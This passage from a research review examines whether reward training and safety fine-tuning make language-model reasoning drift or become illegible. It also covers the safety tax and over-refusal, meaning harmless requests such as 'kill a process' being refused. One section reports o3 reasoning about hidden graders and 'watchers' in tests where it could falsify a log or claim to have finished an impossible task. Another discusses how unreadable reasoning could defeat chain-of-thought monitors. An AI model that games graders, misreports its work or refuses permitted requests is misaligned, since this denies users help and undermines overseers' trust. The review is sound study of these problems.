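| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After SFT | Legibility difference |
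|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often gave the right answer and then went on to invent and answer new questions. Because the scoring program graded the last answer, Qwen could make about two thirds of its gain just by learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and only their chains became harder to follow than those of the SFT models. The differences barely changed when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy.

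One problem concerned a dog groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama reached the right answer of $70, but it also wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", although the question gave no price for the dog. This looks like semantic drift, but it is only one example.

Reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were also worse than their SFT counterparts at following other runs of the same model. Each run seems to have developed its own habits, much as each pair of agents in a game can settle on its own code.

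The evidence for the role of novelty is suggestive but limited. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen, which also differs from the others in many other ways. The baseline is also SFT on human-written solutions, so part of the gap could come from SFT making chains more legible rather than from reward training making them less legible. SFT on refusals or on another model's reasoning might not have this benefit.

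### Why reward training may change a model less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more probable. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

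As the reward-trained models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT models that reached similar accuracy on the new task lost much more on those benchmarks. *Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern, although its reward training did include a KL penalty.

The explanation is that reward training is on-policy, which means that the model learns from text it has just written itself. Imagine keeping only a model's successful answers, in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues show that this gives the distribution closest to the original model that always succeeds. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reward training ends at

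π† = argmin KL(π‖π₀),

the closest to the starting model π₀ of all the models with perfect reward. SFT moves towards its examples, however far away they are.

To test whether on-policy text was the cause, the researchers compared four training methods. The two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. In a small image-classification task with many equally correct labels, the researchers could calculate which correct labels lay closest to the original model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reward training. The choice of training text therefore mattered more than the algorithm.

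The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, also predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in the image task and 71% in the language models. But in a small comparison in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had moved almost equally far by a different measure of distance, and one kept 83% of its earlier ability while the other kept 95%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting, and that reward training preserves more of a model's internal circuits than SFT.

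Theorem 1 and *RL's Razor* are compatible. The theorem concerns the furthest that reward training could move a model, while Shenfeld and colleagues describe where it tends to move one. They also measure distance from the starting model, not from human language, so SFT on well-written human text could increase that distance while bringing the model closer to human language.

A model can stay close to the original and still lose some of its abilities. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on five recent tasks, one after another, chosen because they were unfamiliar to the model. Its average on 11 general benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT. Rewarding the right answer again did not protect the text around it, and they had to penalise answers of fewer than 20 words to stop the model from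 collapsing into very short replies.

Reward training can make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the better-scoring answers from reward-training runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. For a Llama model learning to program, accuracy ended 12.4 points below the best level reached on each problem with the original order, compared with 4.3 points with the shuffled order. The dataset contained the same questions throughout, but the model learned from different questions and answers as it changed.

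### What this predicts for safety fine-tuning

For safety training with a reward, a lot depends on whether the model already knows how to behave safely. *ThinkSafe* gives this a number. If a model's replies to a prompt pass the safety classifier with probability α, the smallest possible shift to a model that always passes is

KL = −ln α.

A model that passes half the time needs a shift of only 0.69. One that passes once in a thousand tries needs 6.9.

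Many models already know how to refuse. The *ThinkSafe* method tells a model that a prompt is harmful and should be refused, then uses the model's own replies that pass the classifier for SFT. For such a model, refusing is probably more like GSM8K was for Qwen than for Llama. Sullivan and Koller, like Shenfeld and colleagues, would then predict little drift from a safety reward. According to *RL's Razor*, SFT on another model's text should do more damage because it pulls the model towards unfamiliar writing, though Theorem 2 shows only that the damage is finite.

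The results for Qwen3-0.6B in *ThinkSafe* fit this prediction. The unsafe score below is the average of harmful replies on three tests and refusals of harmless prompts, so lower is better.

| Training | Source of the text | Unsafe score | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2% | 45.0% |
| STAR-1 | Larger model | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| SafeChain | Larger model | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| ThinkSafe | The model itself, before training | 29.7% | 44.0% |
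| GRPO with safety reward | The model itself, during training | 37.0% | 45.7% |

The model lost 3 to 5 points of reasoning accuracy when it learned from a larger model's text, and about 1 point or none when it learned from its own text. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found a better balance between safety and reasoning when a model learned from its own current outputs.

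The size of the other model does not explain the loss. *ThinkSafe* trained Qwen3-1.7B on refusals written by a similarly sized model from another family, and Qwen's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. But on Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 and SafeChain each raised reasoning accuracy by more than 2 points.

Jia and colleagues compared SFT and reward training on the same STAR-1 prompts. Reward training made both of their main models safer than SFT did, but its advantage in average reasoning accuracy was only 1.4 points for one model and 0.4 for the other. SFT had not lowered either model's average below its level before training. Their reward training also used a KL penalty, as did the GRPO run in *ThinkSafe*, so neither experiment isolates the effect of a safety reward.

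These comparisons concern the safety tax, not language drift. A model could keep its reasoning accuracy while its chain of thought became harder to read, as the GSM8K experiment suggests. The risk of drift should be greatest when the reward covers only the final answer and the safe behaviour is new to the model, for example when a model with no earlier safety training must learn to apply a complicated policy.

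## What has been measured in language models after safety fine-tuning?

Researchers have mostly measured what models can do after safety fine-tuning, and rarely how they write. The usual experiment is to train a finished reasoning model on about a thousand safety examples and compare its scores on mathematics, science and harmful requests before and after. These scores can show a loss of ability but not language drift.

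### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues trained each of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models (s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model) on either DirectRefusal or their SafeChain sample. All three models started as the same ordinary Qwen model but had learned to reason in different ways. The table gives their harmful scores and their accuracy on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

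| Model | Safety data | GPQA accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | None | 58.6% | 60.4 |
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | None | 55.6% | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1 |
| LIMO | None | 49.5% | 29.5 |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5 |

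DirectRefusal lowered the models' scores on this test by 15 to 23 points. The models lost everything they had gained from learning to reason, and two fell below the original Qwen model's 40.4%. SafeChain lowered scores by 1 to 8 points. It did not make LIMO safer, since LIMO's harmful score rose slightly.

On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, s1.1's score fell from 91.6% to 48.8% with DirectRefusal but only to 87.4% with SafeChain. On a 30-problem math contest from 2024, it went from 12 correct answers to 4 with DirectRefusal and to 9 with SafeChain. The three-problem drop with SafeChain could easily be chance, but the MATH500 drop with DirectRefusal is too large to be.

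These are losses of ability, and the sample replies that Huang and colleagues print from the trained models are fluent.

### Why one-line refusals cost more

The two datasets probably reduce accuracy by different amounts because their chains of thought differ in length. Every DirectRefusal example has the same six words in place of a chain of thought. Over five passes through the data, the model is trained on those six words 5,000 times and never on a long chain. If it also skips the reasoning on a contest problem, it will answer before it has worked anything out. SafeChain's refusals follow several paragraphs of deliberation, so the model still trains on long chains. Comparing the length of the models' chains on mathematics problems would test this explanation, but Huang and colleagues report only accuracy.

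*ThinkSafe* comes closer to a test with a variant of its method that removes the chains of thought from the model's self-written refusals but keeps them in its answers to harmless prompts. Reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 44.0% to 42.0% for Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers suspect that switching between responses with and without chains of thought destabilizes the model, but they have not isolated this cause. These losses are much smaller than those in the table above, perhaps partly because *ThinkSafe* used low-rank updates, which limit how much training can change the weights.

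Chain length does not fully explain the damage, however, because a fixed formula may do harm even at the end of a longer chain. In the R1-ACT dataset, harmful examples contain three steps of reasoning about the request, a fixed closing sentence saying that no further consideration is needed, and a blank answer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on several safety datasets. R1-ACT cut its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 57.8% to 21.1%, close to the 18.5% left by DirectRefusal. STAR-1, whose chains run to several paragraphs and vary with the request, left it at 40.7%.

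### Text written by another model

Fine-tuning on SafeChain, a safety dataset generated by a related DeepSeek model, lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point. Huang and colleagues guessed that a model loses less capability when the safety data resembles its own output. But the fine-tuning also made the model only slightly safer, so the drop may have been small because the model learned little from the data.

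Xie and colleagues tested the guess by having the model put each chain of thought and refusal in the safety data into its own words before training on it. In one example, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or referred to the rewriting task, they used the original text instead. They then ran supervised fine-tuning as usual.

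Before safety training, the model's average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% and its safety rate was 38.3%.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety rate, original text | Safety rate, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal at a small cost in safety. With the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 it recovered about 60%.

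Xie and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the data and the model's own way of writing is a primary cause of the safety tax. But rewriting the data both makes the text more familiar to the model and replaces one sentence repeated a thousand times with many different sentences. The gains were large for the two datasets that rely on a formula and small for STAR-1, which another model wrote without such a formula. If unfamiliar style were the main problem, STAR-1 should have gained more. Having a different model rewrite the data would help separate the two effects.

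*ThinkSafe* provides better evidence that familiarity with the training text matters. It trained Qwen and DeepSeek models on each other's text, and both reasoned worse afterward. Qwen3-1.7B's large loss in reasoning ability might have come from copying the DeepSeek model's weaker reasoning, but copying can't explain why the DeepSeek model also got worse after training on text from a stronger reasoner.

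*ThinkSafe* also measured how unfamiliar the data was to each model, using the model's perplexity on it before training. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on its own safety data and 7.35 on STAR-1. A perplexity of 7.35 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens at every step. Yet training on STAR-1 left this model's reasoning accuracy unchanged at 65%. Unfamiliar text seems to raise the risk of a safety tax but doesn't always cause one.

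Training a model on its own text is not enough to make it safe. *ThinkSafe* tested this by leaving out the instruction to refuse. The researchers sampled five replies to each prompt and kept the prompt only if the classifier judged all five safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time, so the model has little to learn from most of the prompts that remain. For Qwen3-8B, the average of the rates of harmful replies and needless refusals was 19.6% before training and 21.3% after it. With the instruction to refuse, the average fell to 4.5%.

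### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Safety fine-tuning can cause over-refusal without reducing reasoning accuracy. *ThinkSafe* reports that after Qwen3-8B was trained on DirectRefusal, its reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.0%, but its refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 0.4% to 37.6%. These prompts resemble dangerous requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

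Very little safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts at first. After training on ten DirectRefusal examples, it refused 48%, almost as many as after 1,000. It refused 56% after training on ten harmful examples from the R1-ACT dataset, but 19% after training on the full dataset, which includes 100 harmless requests with helpful answers.

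Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the wording of the refusals was the cause. They split each safety answer into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason why the request is harmful. Then they trained copies of the same model on different versions of 256 safety answers, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests from XSTest and with harmful requests from AdvBench.

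| Version of the safety answers | Harmless requests (XSTest) | Harmful requests (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% |
| One of 15 different statements, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason, then statement | 60% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% |

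Dropping the statement nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that the model answered, but it also raised compliance with a second set of harmful requests from 2% to 6%.

Opening every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, did almost as much damage as opening each one with a refusal. Varying the opening statement reduced the damage. Liang and colleagues' proof about a small classifier suggested the conjecture that fixed wording contributes to over-refusal, and both results fit it.

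Kim and Kim also removed words from the prompts to see which most affected the model's choice of first token. In the model trained on statements and reasons, the most influential words merely looked risky in 48 of 79 harmless prompts and were uninformative in another 24. In the model trained on reasons alone, they were relevant to the request in 78 of the 79.

In a more direct test, they added the refusal statement only to training answers to questions containing one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance with those same questions stayed at 88% or above when other words were chosen. For "kill", compliance fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of only three questions out of 50. A single word can therefore become linked to refusal, though the effect was sometimes small.

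Kim and Kim describe a reliance on superficial cues. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a process, the refusal could also be interpreted as semantic drift, with "kill" now meaning only violence to the model. Kim and Kim do not make that interpretation, and some of their own evidence suggests that the model still understands the words. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on statements and reasons refused, but it also advised caution when handling balloons and began to recommend a way to learn how to blow one up, so it had apparently not confused inflating a balloon with an explosion.

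The effect also appeared without any training. Kim and Kim put a few sample answers in the prompt of the original Llama model. The model answered 52% of the harmless XSTest requests when the safety samples included refusal statements and 81% when they gave only reasons. The weights were identical in both cases, so this gap cannot come from a lasting change in what the model's words mean.

The more cautious reading is that "kill" keeps its meaning and also becomes a trigger for refusal. None of these over-refusal experiments shows a change in the model's own use of a word comparable to the one in the translation game, where the agents wrote "punk" instead of "child". A simple check would be to ask a model that refuses the question to paraphrase "kill a process". Kim and Kim also started from models with no instruction training, so their comparison isolates the effect of wording but does not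 measure how safety fine-tuning changes a finished model.

### When a judge cannot make sense of the answer

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that a model refusing every request would get a perfect score on any safety benchmark. Incoherent answers can lower the score.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. One task was ARC, a set of school science questions answered with a single letter. Some models carried this format over to the unsafe questions. Their single-letter replies were useless and couldn't help anyone do harm, but Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of them as unsafe. After ARC training, the share of replies judged harmful rose from 6.8% to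 35.8% for the most accurate version of Qwen3-8B, and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues think the classifier was mistaking a loss of ability for a loss of safety, probably because its training data contained few incoherent replies. They measured coherence by the replies' perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Across versions of Qwen3-4B, the share of replies classified as harmful rose as the replies became less predictable. The researchers recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. This would catch strings of letters but miss semantic drift, such as a stock refusal given to the wrong question.

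None of this training used safety data, so the experiment is evidence of measurement problems rather than damage from safety fine-tuning. The same problems could affect the safety-tax studies, which rely on similar classifiers. After R1-ACT training, Xie and colleagues' model had a safety rate of 98.4% on three tests judged mainly by Llama Guard. On a fourth test, with a different judge, 40% of its replies counted as harmful. The questions also differed, so the change of judge may not explain the gap. But R1-ACT teaches a model to leave its answer blank when it refuses, and two classifiers could easily score a blank answer differently.

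*ThinkSafe* has a related weakness because the researchers used Llama Guard both to choose the training replies and to count harmful replies afterwards. Matching the classifier's judgments may have given their method a slight advantage over DirectRefusal and STAR-1 in the safety scores, but it would not affect the reasoning results.

Even for fluent text, the choice of judge can change the conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on ordinary instructions and found that between the first and last passes through the training data, its harmful replies often became rarer while it complied with more unsafe requests. This can happen when the model responds to an unsafe request with harmless advice, which one judge counts as compliance and the other counts as safe.

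### Direct measures of wording

Few studies directly measure fluency, vocabulary or diversity after narrow safety fine-tuning, though more do so after general fine-tuning. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training methods using Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap among a model's outputs, and uses a language model to rate the outputs' quality. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning and finds that vocabulary diversity can rise or fall depending on the model and the measure. Fine-tuning therefore does not always narrow a model's vocabulary, and a claim that safety fine-tuning does so needs direct evidence.

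We have better evidence about safety training data than about how models write after training on it. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) measures the variety of words and phrases in safety data and finds heavy reuse of openings such as "I'm sorry, but". It also reports that models trained on this data tend to refuse harmless requests. Such repetition could narrow a model's style, but a model might write stock refusals to harmful requests and still write normally about everything else.

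Xie and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect on other writing. They compared their models' answers to MATH500 problems before and after DirectRefusal training, using two measures of shared wording and two of similar meaning. As they increased the number of safety examples from 100 to 600, the answers became less like the original model's on all four measures, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, they kept 600 examples and increased the share that the model had rewritten. Similarity mostly recovered, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The two experiments give different accuracies, 16.4% and 29.0%, for what appears to be the same training on 600 original examples, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

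The wording of the mathematics answers clearly changed, but this is not yet evidence of language drift. The answers were compared with the model's earlier answers, not with human usage, and a shorter or wrong answer also lowers the similarity. Xie and colleagues attribute the low overlap in wording to repeated safety templates, which they saw in the models' replies to XSTest. If the models also answered mathematics problems with "I should not answer this question!", much of this safety tax would be over-refusal written in ordinary English. Counting the refusals among the mathematics answers would show how much of the loss they explain.

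## Did safety training change how reasoning models write their reasoning?

Safety training probably changed how one model, OpenAI's o3, writes its reasoning. o3 became known for chains of thought containing strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", and a researcher who studied its training says that this kind of repetition appeared mostly after safety training. But o3 had already started using some words in new ways before that, while OpenAI was training it only to get better at tasks. All of this evidence is observational, since it comes from reading the text of finished models and saved checkpoints and counting what appears in it. Nobody has published an experiment that changes only the safety training.

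### New meanings before safety training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They looked for reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, so they had to work out which words the model used for graders and monitors. Some were unexpected, such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator".

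The model rarely used them early in this training. Later it used them more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the story in the prompt, such as a hidden grader. The counts come from five test scenarios. In one, the model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty, and in another it can claim to have finished an impossible coding task.

The name "Redwood" also seems to have taken on a wider meaning. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed a test to organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios, they found "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in passages about deception, evaluation or alignment.

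These changes look like semantic drift, but weaker than the drift in the translation game, where "punk" came to mean "child". Monitors watch, so "watchers" is a reasonable name for them. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on AI, compares the new terms to ordinary jargon and says that bored nine-year-olds invent stranger language in five minutes. Schoen disagrees, saying the change is more than a slight shift towards a formal sense.

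The counts cannot fully settle this, because the model was also reasoning about oversight more often. Someone who starts talking mostly about football will mostly use "pitch" to refer to a field, even if the word still means what it did before. A better test would be to give the model a story that includes an ordinary scoreboard and check whether a reader could still tell which scoreboard the model meant.

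The checkpoints come from a single training run, so differences between companies, base models or datasets cannot explain the change. The task reward is the most likely cause, although there was no parallel run without it to confirm this.

Drift of this kind is hard to find. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot "watchers" and "scoreboard", because both are ordinary words that appeared in plausible sentences. Words like "disclaim" and "overshadow" are easier to catch, since a program can compare how often they occur in the reasoning and in web text. An earlier analysis by Schoen and other researchers found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in the reasoning as on the web. The odd words were more common in answers to GPQA science questions than in tests for scheming, so they were not just a reaction to prompts about AI safety.

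### Repetition after safety training

Schoen later said in online discussions that the long repetitions in o3's reasoning seem to come almost entirely from safety training. OpenAI had applied SFT directly to the reasoning text as part of deliberative alignment, which trains models on a written safety policy. In samples from before that stage, Schoen saw much semantic drift but not the extreme repetition. This surprised Schoen, who had not known it when the earlier analysis appeared.

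The samples suggest that the odd vocabulary predates safety training. All the reasoning that Schoen and Nitishinskaya print comes from a checkpoint before safety training, and it already includes "(makes illusions)" and "They can inspect vantage of conversation". Schoen's team also found that the unusual terms on their list became more common during capability training. One of them, "autop", went from almost no use to frequent use, apparently as a loose name for anything related to software testing. So o3 probably already used these strange words, and safety training made it repeat them.

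The two changes are different kinds of drift and seem to have different causes. The new meanings are semantic drift and appeared during training with a task reward, while the repetition is structural drift and appeared after the model had imitated safety examples. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the communication games, where the task reward damaged grammar and imitation helped restore it.

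One possible explanation is that the safety examples, whose reasoning comes from a model, already contained odd text. If some of them included a phrase such as "disclaim disclaim", SFT would have made the model more likely to write it. Sullivan and Koller's theorem that SFT limits drift would not rule this out, because the limit depends on the dataset. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the examples.

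The evidence for Schoen's observation is also weaker than the word counts. It is based on reading samples from before and after, and Schoen has not published a count of repetitions at each checkpoint. OpenAI's safety training includes reinforcement learning as well as SFT, and the company has not said what else it did between the last capability checkpoint and the released model. Any of these steps could have contributed.

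### Is o3 a special case?

Schoen argues that semantic drift happens by default when developers reward a model only for outcomes and do nothing to protect its language. Schoen compares o3's reasoning before safety training to personal notes in a shorthand that has changed over the years until nobody else can read it.

The pseudonymous writers 1a3orn and Nostalgebraist doubt that o3 is typical. Nostalgebraist has read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families, and finds all of it much closer to ordinary English than o3's, including o3's samples from before safety training. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had much more reinforcement learning. If task rewards inevitably made reasoning strange, the strongest models should write the strangest text, but Nostalgebraist sees no such pattern across companies.

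Later OpenAI models add little independent evidence. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the odd words that o3 often used, such as "marinade" and "illusions". 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained these models partly on text written by o3. If so, they inherited its habits, and treating them as new cases would count the same evidence twice. Other signs of drift have grown in some newer models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

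1a3orn also examined a model from another company, DeepSeek-V3.2, using puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names. The shortened names saved few tokens, if any. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a passage of 92 tokens would have needed only 89 with the names written out. This weakens the explanation that the model was starting to develop a compressed private language because DeepSeek had penalised long reasoning.

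Reasoning models sometimes switch into Chinese too, and in one such phrase 1a3orn noticed a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound, which a language model doesn't do. 1a3orn concludes that models write this way because they are imitating people's hurried notes. If so, much of this clipped writing is a shift from one kind of human writing to another rather than language drift, though readers may find the second kind harder to follow.

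Schoen replies that nobody is predicting a completely new language. A model that uses only English words can still become impossible to monitor if enough of those words change meaning. 1a3orn's evidence is about abbreviations and grammar, so it does not rule this out.

### Fourteen models and a faulty server

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the main attempt to measure legibility across many models. Jose compared 14 reasoning models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote their answers in coherent prose. Claude models were more legible. Within a family trained in the same way, larger models tended to be less legible, and all models became less legible on harder questions.

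GPT-4o scored each chain of thought on how hard it was to read, with higher scores for less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's text about 3.3.

Nostalgebraist, who had found R1's reasoning readable in ordinary use, suspected that the problem was the service hosting the model. Jose had reached R1 through an intermediary that passes requests to several hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model produce what Nostalgebraist calls "token soup". One of Jose's examples begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts". In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), Nostalgebraist reran the R1 test with the same code, 100 GPQA questions and judge, but a different host.

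| Measure | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | about 20% | none |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The new host's text was easier to read and more often right. No chain scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 had faults such as repetition and awkward chemical notation. The accuracy gap was largest on the questions where the original text had been worst. The original host got 78% of these wrong, and the new host got 48% wrong. This makes it unlikely that the gibberish was a private code, or that the new host was running a damaged copy of the model.

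Replying to Nostalgebraist, Jose accepted most of the criticism and agreed that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that the judge may also have given high scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. Jose thinks the QwQ results may depend less on the host, but is not confident of that.

Jose also tested whether the illegible text was useful by cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible and having the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the model needed the illegible text, but the cut also removed reasoning time and any readable steps that came later. Another researcher tried a related test on QwQ and found that less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. In a separate analysis of 100 samples for each of 100 questions, Jose found very little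 overall relation between legibility and correctness.

Jose and Nostalgebraist agree that strange reasoning may be better than no reasoning but worse than plain reasoning. In that case, a model could come to depend on its strange reasoning without gaining anything from the strangeness.

Jose's comparison could not show what safety training does, even without the faulty host, because the 14 models also differ in size, base model, data and reward. Jose still thinks Schoen's claims about o3 hold up well, since they rest on OpenAI's own checkpoints and not on this paper.

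### Different tests of legibility

A second large comparison found the reasoning much easier to follow. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the reasoning of five models from 0 to 4 on whether the user could follow it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% of the maximum, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored lowest at 97.3%. No chain scored below 2. Reasoning lost points mainly for being repetitive or convoluted, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

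The rater would probably have noticed text like o3's. Emmons and colleagues tested it on reasoning chains they had deliberately damaged, including some rewritten to imitate the odd style described in Schoen's earlier analysis. Changes meant to reduce legibility lowered the scores to between 0 and 50%. But Emmons and colleagues could not test o3 itself, because OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning they needed.

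They also rated only chains that led to correct answers, to avoid confusing poor legibility with poor ability. This is sensible for their purpose, but it can hide drift. In the data from Jose's original host, about 70% of the least legible chains ended in a wrong answer, so this filter would have removed most of them.

Ratings like these are weak evidence about semantic drift. A sentence about what the "watchers" might check is easy to follow, so a rater has no reason to mark it down, even if the reader misunderstands it. Measures of fluency had the same weakness in the communication games.

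Other tests rank the models quite differently. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that researchers have defined legibility in several incompatible ways. They measure it by giving a small model progressively longer opening sections of a larger model's chain of thought and recording how often the small model reaches the right answer. They collected about 84,000 chains from 12 open models.

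On this test a version of R1 came third. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, came near the bottom, although Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7% for legibility. Its chains are short and contain little repetition, so they are easy to read, but they may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Which model's reasoning seems more legible depends on whether a person wants clear sentences or complete explanations. Like Emmons and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues left out models whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A summary in good English would hide any drift in the language of the reasoning itself.

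### Invented jargon in Claude models

Jose's results and Nostalgebraist's reading both put Claude among the more legible models. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, says that its reasoning is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. The reasoning contains more jargon and clipped phrasing and, on rare occasions, passages that are almost completely illegible. Some people who tried the model before its release also complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow.

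The worst cases of illegible reasoning come from training. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts and found illegible reasoning in a few reinforcement learning tasks that required very long chains of reasoning. The model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. In most long attempts at a card puzzle near the end of training, its reasoning started in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible.

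The printed example strings together card symbols, arrows and capital letters with hyphens. "Celled" seems to mean that a card has been moved to a holding cell, and rows of skulls seem to mark dead ends. The passage also includes a German curse and ends with a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH". This is structural drift, since the grammar has almost gone, but a player of the same game might still recover some of the meaning. It looks more like a person's frantic notes than like o3's "disclaim disclaim illusions".

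The model usually returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. Jose described the same switch between garbled reasoning and clear answers in other models. This switch fits what the games suggested, that language changes most where nothing depends on an outside reader understanding it.

None of this suggests that safety training was the cause. The most extreme text came from a card puzzle, and Anthropic does not say why it appeared. If anything, the example supports Schoen's claim that a task reward can push reasoning away from ordinary language, and it weakens the idea that only OpenAI's models write unreadable reasoning. But Anthropic's example covers a few unusual tasks, while o3's odd words appeared across many kinds of question.

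### Why comparing companies does not settle the dispute

A developer can influence how a model reasons by starting it off with clear examples, rewarding it for staying in one language, penalising long chains of reasoning, or letting the system that assigns rewards see the reasoning. Companies publish few of these details, and some have not known them accurately themselves.

DeepSeek has been relatively open about its training. It trained R1-Zero with rewards and no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) beforehand, and found that the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, it added SFT on readable examples and a reward for consistent language. Schoen treats this as evidence that outcome rewards harm legibility unless developers step in. Nostalgebraist answers that even R1-Zero is easier to read than o3, and that Jose's scores for R1-Zero and R1 are close. The similar scores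 are weak evidence, though, because the faulty host may have raised R1's score.

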